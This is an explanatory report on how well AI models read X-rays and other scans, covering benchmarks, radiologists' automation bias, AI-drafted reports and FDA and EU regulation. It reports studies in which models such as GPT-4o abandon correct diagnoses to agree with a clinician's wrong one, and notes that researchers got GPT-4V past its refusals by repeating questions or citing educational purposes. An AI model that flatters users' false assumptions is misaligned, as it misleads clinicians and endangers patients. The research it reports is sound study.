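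In a test with 31,975 questions, Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 percentage points. The gap was much larger when the user assumed something false. On 320 normal scans, the models avoided reporting a significant abnormality this often:

| Request | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Assumes there is a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |

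When the request included a wrong diagnosis, Neuro-VL was right 90.2% of the time on 246 MRI scans that showed a tumour or a stroke, while GPT-5.4 was right only 44.5% of the time.

This is the strongest evidence so far that training can reduce prompt bias, but it doesn't show that the medical images made the difference. Neuro-VL was trained to correct false assumptions, and OpenAI could train a general-purpose model to do the same. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.4, and the test included no Claude or Gemini model. All the scans came from archives. A study of clinicians using Neuro-VL is under way.

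Training a model on medical data doesn't alone guarantee a good result. NeuroVFM, an earlier brain-scan model from the same group, trailed Neuro-VL by 23.0 points and GPT-5.4 by about 7. Mall and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists compared reports from several models. Harrison.Rad 1, the company's own earlier model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 5.7%, followed by the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 at 10.8%. MAIRA-2 and MedRAX, both built for chest X-rays, had rates of 19.3% and 53.8%.

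The results for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers, are even worse. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes an August 2026 study from Kobe University that used 154 films with a nodule and 93 without. CT scans had confirmed the nodules, which averaged 17 millimetres across.

| Model | Trained for medicine? | Nodules found | Clear films passed |
|---|---|---|---|
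| LLaVA-Rad | Yes | 27.3% | 71.0% |
| RadVLM | Yes | 11% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 7.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | Yes | 5.2% | 100% |
| CheXpert Plus | Yes | 0.6% | 95.7% |

LLaVA-Rad reported a nodule on 27.3% of the films that had one and on 29.0% of those that didn't, so its lead doesn't reflect any ability to detect nodules. Only RadVLM and MedGemma did better than chance, and they missed around nine out of ten nodules or more.

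The prompts probably lowered these figures. Five of the models were asked for a "concise report" in a prompt that didn't mention nodules, and the sixth got no text at all. The models might have found more nodules if asked about them directly. The two general-purpose models were also small, so the study provides little evidence about the best models of 2026.

Specialisation also has a drawback. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (October 2026) tested how well models judge whether medical images line up correctly. It found that small models trained for one version of the task matched or beat leading general-purpose models on it, but did less well on other versions. A hospital would have to tune and validate such a model for each use.

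### Purpose-built systems

Most direct comparisons use research networks rather than products that regulators have cleared. On children's wrist X-rays, *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* found that three commercial general-purpose models did worse than an image-recognition network trained for the task. The general-purpose models were right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

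The choice of fractures explains some of this. In *Benchmarking Gemini 1.5 Pro in Pediatric Emergency Radiology*, an older Gemini model found 90.2% of children's fractures and correctly labeled 87.1% of the healthy images as normal. More than a third of those fractures were displaced, meaning the broken ends had moved apart, and Gemini found all of them. Most of the wrist fractures in the other study were slight buckles in the bone.

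Tests comparing a current general-purpose model with a cleared product on the same images are hard to find. Unlike the general-purpose models, the cleared products have results from ordinary hospital patients. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) reports on RBfracture, a program sold in Europe for finding broken limbs. On 1,500 consecutive patients, the program raised clinicians' sensitivity by 11 percentage points without lowering their specificity. But it found only 75% of hand and wrist fractures at one hospital, compared with 91% to 94% at the others.

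Performance can differ even more between studies. Morton's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* describes a study in which Luiken and colleagues in Munich compared three commercial programs. The program from Radiobotics, the maker of RBfracture, found 61% of all fractures, while the other two found 76% and 79%. All three did poorly on patients with several fractures, as did the chatbots in ClinEdge. Luiken and colleagues conclude that the programs should assist radiologists rather than replace them.

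Tuberculosis screening is the main exception. The World Health Organization recommends three purpose-built programs in place of human readers for screening chest X-rays, according to *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*. Many of the countries that need this screening have few radiologists. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* reports a sensitivity of 86% to 91% for the programs, at least as high as general physicians'. The task is also unusually forgiving, because the software looks for a single disease and a suspicious film leads to a laboratory test rather than straight to treatment.

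## Why is an expert check needed, and how well does it work?

Software leaves many errors in place, so a qualified reader still has to check both the findings a model reports and the images it calls normal. In experiments, radiologists catch many of these errors but also accept many, especially when the software has missed something. AI-written drafts save time, and the main study from a working hospital found no drop in quality, but the study was too small to detect a slight rise in serious errors.

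### An illustrative example

Suppose a model reads 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 of which show a disease, with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular model. It flags 40 of the 50 sick patients and misses 10. It also raises false alarms on 20% of the 950 healthy patients, which is 190. The share of its alarms that are right is

40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

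Most of the alarms are false because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 19 to 1. If half the patients had the disease, 80% of the alarms would be right, but 20% of the all-clears would be wrong.

In the original example, 760 of the 770 all-clears are right, but each patient had only a 5% chance of disease to begin with. An all-clear lowers that chance to 1.3%. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan, biopsy or chest tube. A miss can mean that a patient goes home with a worsening collapsed lung or starts cancer treatment months late.

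Now add a radiologist with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, whose errors are independent of the model's:

| Who reads what | Sick patients found | Sick patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40 | 10 | 190 |
| Radiologist checks only the alarms | 36 | 14 | about 10 |
| Radiologist checks only the all-clears | 49 | 1 | 228 |
| Radiologist reads every film without the model | 45 | 5 | about 48 |

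If the radiologist checks only the images the model flags, nearly all the false alarms are removed, but almost three times as many patients with the condition are missed as when the radiologist works without the model. Checking only the images the model clears finds nearly every patient with the condition but leaves all 190 of the model's false alarms in place.

A radiologist who reads every film can still benefit from the model by looking again wherever their readings differ. The model flags 4 of the 5 patients whom the radiologist missed, but it also flags about 180 healthy patients whom the radiologist correctly passed. Finding those 4 therefore means looking again at about 185 films. After dozens of false alarms in a row, the radiologist could easily start dismissing the model's flags without a proper look.

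### What a real check involves

A radiologist should read the film, with the history and any earlier films, and write down the findings before opening the model's report. They should then compare the report with their own findings one by one and look again at each disagreement. If they first read a chatbot report that describes a small pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on the right, they will probably go straight to the top of the right lung and may find a line there that looks convincing.

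*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, describes similar designs. The pathologist reads the slide before the software shows its markings, can switch the markings on and off, and gets calibrated probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. The software also records each time the pathologist overrides it, so the hospital can later check whether the pathologist was right.

Hadar (2026) reports in *First Interpret It Yourselves, Then Turn to AI* that doctors in Israel have a new instruction to make their own interpretation before turning to AI. Senior figures at a health conference had warned that doctors could become a rubber stamp for AI. A law can require a clinician to sign each report, but a signature doesn't show that anyone read the image independently.

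However, a radiologist who reads the image before seeing the AI draft saves little or no reading time, and saving time is a major reason for hospitals to use AI drafts. Starting from the draft is faster but makes the radiologist's judgment somewhat less independent.

### When the model already has the doctor's opinion

The model's reading has to be independent too. Doctors often give a chatbot their own view and ask whether it agrees, and models tend to agree with what the user appears to believe. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It tested diagnosis from case descriptions, not specifically image reading.

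Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then got the same case with an expert's list and an instruction to do its own analysis. At least three of the model's diagnoses matched the expert's in 65.8% of runs without the list and 93.5% with it. A doctor reading the second answer could easily have mistaken it for independent confirmation.

Moving towards the expert's list often improved the answer because the list contained the right diagnosis. When Lopez and colleagues instead used lists without the right diagnosis, the share of answers that included that diagnosis fell by 5.4 percentage points on average. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro.

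The value of agreement depends on how often the model would have agreed anyway. Suppose a doctor and a model each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right with a probability of

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%

If the model copies the doctor half the time, the figure falls to about 86%. If it always copies the doctor, the figure stays at 80%, so asking the model adds nothing.

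GPT-4o almost always adopted the clinician's diagnosis. It switched 100% of the time when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, and 97.0% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up a right diagnosis in only about 6% to 7% of such cases, but it also accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time. Its agreement with a clinician is therefore more informative than GPT-4o's.

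For models that agree easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before giving it the doctor's view. If the doctor has to go first, admitting doubt helps. Adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" restored the accuracy that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost when given the misleading lists.

### What wrong advice does to radiologists

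Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Knowable Magazine distinguishes it from automation complacency, which means trusting the machine when it has overlooked something. Most experiments on both use systems built to read mammograms, so the exact figures may not carry over to chatbots.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 40 mammograms looked. The AI suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of them. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

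These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham compared radiologists' readings of 60 mammograms with and without AI. In 14 cases, the AI had missed the cancer. Radiologists found 71% of these cancers without AI and only 39% with it. If the same rates applied to the 10 patients the model missed in the illustrative example, a radiologist would find about seven of them without the model's all-clear and about four with it.

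The radiologists handled false alarms better. In another 14 cases, the AI had marked something harmless. The radiologists' specificity on these was 39% with AI and 21% without it, so they did better with the AI even though it was wrong. Both figures are very low, presumably because these mammograms looked suspicious to people too.

Eye tracking may explain the missed cancers. Radiologists made 0.44 fixations (brief pauses of the eye) per second when the AI had missed a cancer, compared with 0.47 without AI. They also spent less time on images with fewer marks, with a median of 25 seconds for no marks and 34 seconds for four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. But the difference in fixations is small and may not account for such a large drop in sensitivity. The study used one company's software, and its readers had little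 experience of working with AI.

People don't always trust a machine more than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined screening in which a second reader sees the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI rather than a human. But the AI also raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was 80.8% with AI as first reader, compared with 85.0% with a human.

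### Do explanations help?

General-purpose models can explain their diagnoses, which should in principle make errors easier to catch. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases consisting of a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

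| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

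Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures give little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the answer alone. Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The researchers still found an advantage after adjusting for this. But when they kept only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list.

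The high figures for the ranked list also call for some caution. GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases in that format and on only four with step-by-step reasoning, so the two sets of wrong answers came from partly different cases. Some may have been cases that the radiologists would have diagnosed correctly anyway.

A persuasive explanation can make a wrong diagnosis more dangerous. In the August 2026 study of chest imaging that AuntMinnie describes, ten readers assessed 100 cases with a model's help. Better-written explanations made them more likely to accept the model's suggestions, whether right or wrong. In one case, the model mistook another type of tumour for a synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue. It gave a convincing account of the CT scan, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

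### Reports that start from a draft

A radiologist who is given an AI draft edits it instead of writing a report from scratch. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, 2025) studied this in live clinical care at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Chicago, with a model trained on the hospitals' own data. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) is a pilot study with three readers. The researchers had GPT-4 write simulated drafts and planted one to three errors in half of them.

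Two developers have tested their own products. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes a vision-language model for CT scans. The newest results come from Aidoc's study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Other radiologists reviewed the reports without knowing which had started from a draft by First Read, Aidoc's investigational product.

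| Study | Time without draft | Time with draft | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | No difference found on blinded review |
| *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* | 573 seconds | 435 seconds | No significant difference in clinically significant errors |
| *NV-Reason-CT* | 26.3 minutes | 13.1 minutes | Not tested |
| Aidoc | Not given | Not given | Discrepancies fell from 4.4% to 2.4% on CT and from 4.8% to 3.3% on chest X-rays |

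Aidoc's figures are the most encouraging because they suggest that drafts can prevent errors as well as save time, with one fewer important discrepancy in every 50 CT reports. But the figures are preliminary and come from the company that makes the product.

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence from routine work. They compared 11,980 X-rays read with AI drafts with the same number read before the drafts were introduced. However, they didn't randomise the radiologists, and their blinded review covered only 400 reports of each kind. If 4% of ordinary reports contained a serious error, a sample of 400 would include about 16. A rise to 5% would add only four more, far too few to distinguish from chance. Radiologists later corrected 16 of the earlier reports and 17 of the AI-assisted ones, but these counts miss any errors that nobody noticed.

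The pilot study with planted errors comes closest to measuring how well radiologists check drafts. Its result is reassuring, but three readers are too few to show that radiologists rarely miss planted errors.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes a study in which radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays with AI that detected findings. Average reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds on films the AI called normal, but hardly changed on films with findings. The radiologists therefore saved time mainly on the films called normal, where Taib and colleagues found that AI did the most harm.

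Radiologists may also check differently as they get used to the drafts. In a study from Mass General Brigham in Boston, five radiologists used drafts for 756 chest X-rays and accepted a growing share without changes, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. They may have learned which drafts they could trust, or they may have begun to check less carefully. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by planting the same kinds of errors early and late in a study and comparing how many the radiologists catch.

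AI tools can make radiologists more confident without making them more accurate. In a Munich study described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 patients, both unaided and with each of four commercial AI tools. With AI, three radiologists read faster and four were more confident, but none of the tools consistently improved their accuracy. Some combinations of radiologist and tool produced more false alarms.

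### Losing the skill to check

An expert check also depends on the expert staying good at reading images without help. A 2025 Polish study followed doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. The Decoder reports that when they worked without AI, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before they began using it.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall, such as a change in patients or workload. Colonoscopy also differs from reading a stored image, because the doctor has to steer a camera while searching. The result is a good reason to measure whether radiologists lose skill in the same way, but it doesn't show that they do.

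Trainees who start every report from a model's draft may never acquire the skills that experienced radiologists can lose. Hadar reports that senior doctors in Israel share this worry. Both groups would at least keep practising if they read each image before opening the model's text. A hospital could also have its radiologists read some films without AI each month and track their results.

### Radiologists make errors too

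Experts can misread images too, which complicates the case for an expert check. Israeli professionals got only about 37% of difficult X-rays right, despite stating about 80% confidence. Gueta explains that they only had to decide whether a bone X-ray showed a tumour or was normal, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The difficult X-rays apparently misled them. Only 28 of the 78 participants were radiologists, and the others included orthopaedic surgeons and paediatricians, so the 37% doesn't measure radiologists alone.

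On routine chest X-rays, radiologists do far better, but so do some specialised models. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists rated reports by colleagues and by MAIRA-X, a model built to write drafts. They found a critical error in 3.0% of the colleagues' reports and 4.6% of the model's. If the two kinds of error were independent, both reports would contain a critical error on only about one film in 700:

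0.030 × 0.046 ≈ 0.0014

The real figure is probably higher, because a deceptive film can mislead both the radiologist and the model. Even so, they can catch many of each other's errors if they read the film separately. A radiologist who starts from the model's draft loses part of that benefit.

### When an unchecked reading could be better than none

Many places don't have enough radiologists to read every film, let alone to check a model's reading. The alternative to an unchecked reading may then be no reading at all. Whether the unchecked reading is better depends on what each result leads to. In the illustrative example, it does more good than harm if

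40 × *B* > 190 × *C* + 10 × *R*

where *B* is the benefit of finding a sick patient, *C* is the harm of a false alarm, and *R* is the harm of wrongly reassuring a sick patient who would otherwise have sought help. If false reassurance did no harm, finding one sick patient would still have to be worth more than about five false alarms. This is easy to satisfy if an alarm leads to a cheap laboratory test, and much harder if it leads to surgery.

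Tuberculosis screening with purpose-built programs meets these conditions, but there seems to be no comparable evidence for general-purpose models. According to RSNA, a radiologist compared AI models that write chest X-ray reports and found that the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%. A clinic would therefore have to test the exact model it planned to use.

The best specialised models come close to radiologists when experts judge their unedited reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a review, cites a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), AI reports in another study were more sensitive but less specific than radiologists' reports, and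 most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed didn't consider the AI reports reliable enough to replace their own. Because these studies rated reports, they can't show whether patients would do better in a clinic with no radiologist.

Software can also help before a radiologist gets to the X-ray. Huang and colleagues used their model to search 97,651 X-rays for an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. It flagged 78 X-rays, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax, and it found 24 of the 33 urgent cases. Its flags were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to alert the doctors.

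The system worked despite the rarity of the condition because its specificity was 99.9%. At 80%, the specificity in the illustrative example, it would have raised about 19,500 false alarms. The researchers ran it in the background without showing doctors the flags, so no patient has yet benefited. If a hospital used it to move flagged films to the front of the queue, doctors would still read the films of the nine patients it missed, perhaps slightly later than usual.

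When a patient at home asks a chatbot to read a film, a hospital radiologist will usually also read it within days. The main danger is then that the patient acts on the chatbot's reading too soon. In KFF's poll, many people who asked a chatbot about their physical health didn't follow up with a doctor, so nobody may have corrected a false all-clear.

### The expert describes and the model suggests

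*Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* describes writing a radiology report as two steps. The radiologist first identifies the findings, then combines them with the patient's history to reach a conclusion. General-purpose models have done poorly at the first step and much better at the second, so a hospital could have the radiologist read the image and give the model only a written description of it.

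For example, the radiologist might type: "Thin white line parallel to the chest wall at the top of the right lung, no lung markings beyond it, man of 22 with sudden chest pain." The model might then suggest a pneumothorax, a skin fold or a large air-filled blister on the lung, and explain how to tell them apart. The model never receives the film, so it can't invent a line on it, but it can still be wrong about what the reported line means.

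Models can do well with written descriptions. In *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, ChatGPT-4.0 chose the right main diagnosis from written reports on bones and joints 95.7% of the time, compared with 86.5% for ten human readers. The test had only 23 cases with six options each, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared majority answers.

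In the August 2026 chest study, GPT-5, given radiologists' descriptions, was far more accurate than the older GPT-4o, given the images. Some of the difference must come from GPT-5 being the better model, but the study can't show how much.

The benefit to the doctor is less certain. In *The virtual reference radiologist* (Siepmann, Huppertz and colleagues, 2024), six trainee radiologists in Aachen read 40 cases in 2023, first alone and then with GPT-4 available for written questions. The right diagnosis was among their top three in 75.4% of readings without GPT-4 and 78.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Twelve wrong readings became right and four right ones became wrong. The trainees also became more confident, although 7.4% of GPT-4's replies contained hallucinations. The small gain may have come from looking at the same cases twice. Newer models would probably do better.

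Inexperienced doctors need the most help from a model, but they also tend to write the least useful descriptions of an image. Schramm and colleagues in Munich had readers with different levels of experience describe brain MRI scans to a model. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports that the model's suggestions were more accurate when the reader was more experienced, but that experienced readers gained less from them. A novice who mistakes a skin fold for a collapsed lung will describe a collapsed lung, and a model given only that description can't detect the mistake.

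A finding that the radiologist overlooks never reaches the model. To catch it, a hospital would still need a second reading of the image itself, by another radiologist or software validated for that task.

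## What do regulators, developers and radiology bodies require before clinical use?

In the United States and the European Union, a company generally needs authorisation to sell software that reads scans. No general-purpose model seems to have it. MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Chatbots can still accept X-rays because the law regulates products intended for diagnosis, and developers say their chatbots are not intended for that.

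### Why the same model can be regulated or unregulated

US law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, such as diagnosing disease. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the FDA explains that intended use means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from the company's claims, the product's design or how the company distributes it.

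The FDA considers foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, generally not intended to be medical devices. But a product that uses one to read chest X-rays can be a medical device, even if the same model also runs a chatbot.

The company would then have to show that its product is safe and effective, perhaps without knowing what data the model was trained on. It would also need to control updates. As of late 2024, the FDA had never authorised a device whose AI could keep changing after release, so a hospital product built on a chatbot's model would probably have to stay on one fixed version even when the chatbot was updated.

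A disclaimer helps a developer show that its model is not intended for medical use, but it may not be enough. In October 2024, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, publicly invited people to submit X-rays and MRI scans to Grok for analysis. A regulator could treat such a statement as evidence of intended medical use, even if the terms of service disclaim it.

Hallucinations can also make it unclear whether a program counts as a medical device. The FDA gives the example of a program meant to summarise a patient's conversation with a doctor. If it adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, it has done something that a medical device would do and that its maker never intended.

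### Software that analyses images in US law

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that helps doctors make decisions. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or certain other signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or a written radiology report.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
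4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads scans fails the first condition, even if a radiologist checks every answer. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), counts ordinary photographs as medical images if someone analyses them for a medical purpose. The rules therefore still apply to a program that reads a photograph of an X-ray on a screen.

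The guidance isn't binding, but its examples show where the FDA draws the line:

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary and a suggested diagnosis for a professional to revise | Doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Does the same but also analyses the image to produce the findings | Regulates it as a device |
| Ranks possible diagnoses from how an abnormality looks in an image | Regulates it as a device |
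| Uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient needs an urgent transfer | Regulates it as a device |

A hospital may therefore face fewer legal obstacles if radiologists describe the image and a model suggests the diagnosis than if the model is given the image. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, the researcher Bill Lotter identifies two uses for which the FDA reversed its stricter 2022 position, but he expects little change for traditional radiology AI.

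The FDA's leniency toward software that works from written findings doesn't cover specific diagnoses based on information that can't be traced to well-accepted sources. This could be a problem for a model trained on much of the internet. Urgent decisions aren't covered either, because the doctor may not have time to review the software's reasoning. A program that tells a doctor to put in a chest tube immediately for a collapsed lung would probably count as a medical device, even if it never received the X-ray.

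Software that gives recommendations to patients also meets the definition of a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce device rules for some low-risk products. The developer's stated purpose is therefore especially important for a chatbot that anyone can use at home.

### What the FDA has cleared

Most radiology AI reaches the US market through the 510(k) process, which is for low-to-moderate-risk devices that resemble one already legally on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A novel device must instead go through De Novo review if its risk is low to moderate, or premarket approval if its risk is high. A program that writes free-text reports on any finding would probably need one of these, because the FDA hasn't authorised anything similar.

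The FDA does not object in principle to foundation models inside devices. In September 2026 it cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which is built on one, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). But that software detects suspected abnormalities and marks where they are, which is much easier to test than several paragraphs of prose.

Several companies have received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation for software that drafts reports. The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and priority in review, but doesn't allow it to sell the product. In March 2026, Cognita's chest X-ray model reportedly became the first generative AI in radiology to receive it (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc (2026) announced in June that First Read had also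 received it.

Harrison.ai followed in late November with an FDA breakthrough device designation. Its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), says the drafting software is investigational and that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. In the company's own tests, the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. That figure doesn't show how many of these abnormalities a radiologist would have accepted after reading the draft, or how many false findings the drafts contained.

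These products are all specialised for radiology. General-purpose models are further from clearance, since no big developer appears to have applied for permission to sell one for reading scans.

### How could a regulator test a model that accepts anything?

A developer can test a pneumothorax detector on a representative set of chest X-rays, but a general-purpose model accepts any image with any prompt. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA acknowledged that such testing may not be feasible for products with so many possible inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

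The paper suggests assessing the software's competence in somewhat the way medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. The FDA describes two steps before a product reaches patients: benchmark tests and clinical confirmation that it performs as intended. The benchmarks would need careful design, since Asadi and colleagues showed that a small model could beat radiologists on a chest X-ray test without receiving any X-rays. A regulator could guard against this by also running the test with the images removed or swapped.

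The paper also considers letting the developer of a foundation model file information about the model with the FDA, for use when other companies submit products built on it. This could help a company that doesn't know how its supplier trained the model. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each company would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

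None of this is policy yet. The FDA says that *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on October 19.

### The European Union's two sets of rules

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on the manufacturer's intended use for the product, judged by the label, instructions and advertising. Software that provides information for diagnosis is normally in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent certification organisation, called a notified body, must assess the product before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark and sell it.

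The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need this outside assessment. Developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For medical devices, they now apply from August 2, 2028. The Medical Device Regulation still applies in the meantime, so imaging software needs a CE mark.

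Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as documenting the training process. These duties don't include showing that a model can read an X-ray.

European certification doesn't always require a radiologist to check each result. In September 2026, Vara received certification for software that reports normal breast screening exams without direct review by a radiologist, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). The permission covers only exams that this purpose-built system classifies as normal.

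### What developers say about their own models

When OpenAI released GPT-4V in 2023, it wrote in the system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that it did not consider the model fit for any medical function. Huppertz and colleagues quote this warning in their study. GPT-4V at first refused 116 of their 412 requests, but the researchers eventually got a diagnosis for every image by repeating the question or saying it was for educational purposes.

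OpenAI's public statements have since become more favourable to medical use. At its launch in January 2026, OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as supporting medical care but "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Its usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and its developer documentation warns against interpreting specialised scans. Yet OpenAI also advertises how many millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. A user could easily conclude that a product with "Health" in its name is suitable for a question about an X-ray.

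Other developers have given similar warnings. In 2025, Anthropic stated in its documentation that Claude could analyse general medical images but was not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CT and MRI. Google trained MedGemma specifically for medicine, but writes in the model card that the model's outputs are not intended to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. Developers who build on MedGemma have to validate it for their own use.

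These warnings are consistent with the error rates researchers have found, but they also keep the products outside device regulation. They appear mostly in documents that patients are unlikely to read. A warning in the chat when someone uploads a scan would probably reach more patients.

### What radiology bodies ask for

The main radiology bodies accept AI in clinical work but want evidence that it works at the sites that use it. In January 2024 the American College of Radiology, the Radiological Society of North America, the European Society of Radiology and their Canadian and Australasian counterparts published a joint statement on buying and using AI. They advise hospitals to evaluate a tool before introducing it and to keep monitoring its safety and stability afterwards. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists gives similar advice in its guidance on deploying AI.

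Checking a tool locally takes more images than a hospital might expect. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 of which show a pneumothorax, and the model finds 45. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 8 percentage points

so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 384 films with a pneumothorax, or nearly 7,700 films in all if 5% of patients have one. The hospital would have to repeat at least part of this work whenever the developer replaced the model. Small hospitals can't easily do this alone, which is a good argument for pooling results in a shared registry.

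The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) set out their views on US regulation in early 2026, when the FDA was considering a petition to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review. Requests from the ACR (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and other specialists, included qualified users, more transparency and compulsory participation in registries that monitor performance, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*. The ACR runs such a registry, so it has some interest in that condition.

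RSNA warned that the exemption would let entirely new products into clinical use without FDA review, including products built on new kinds of model. It also noted that few AI devices have gone through prospective trials, which follow patients from the start rather than reusing old scans.

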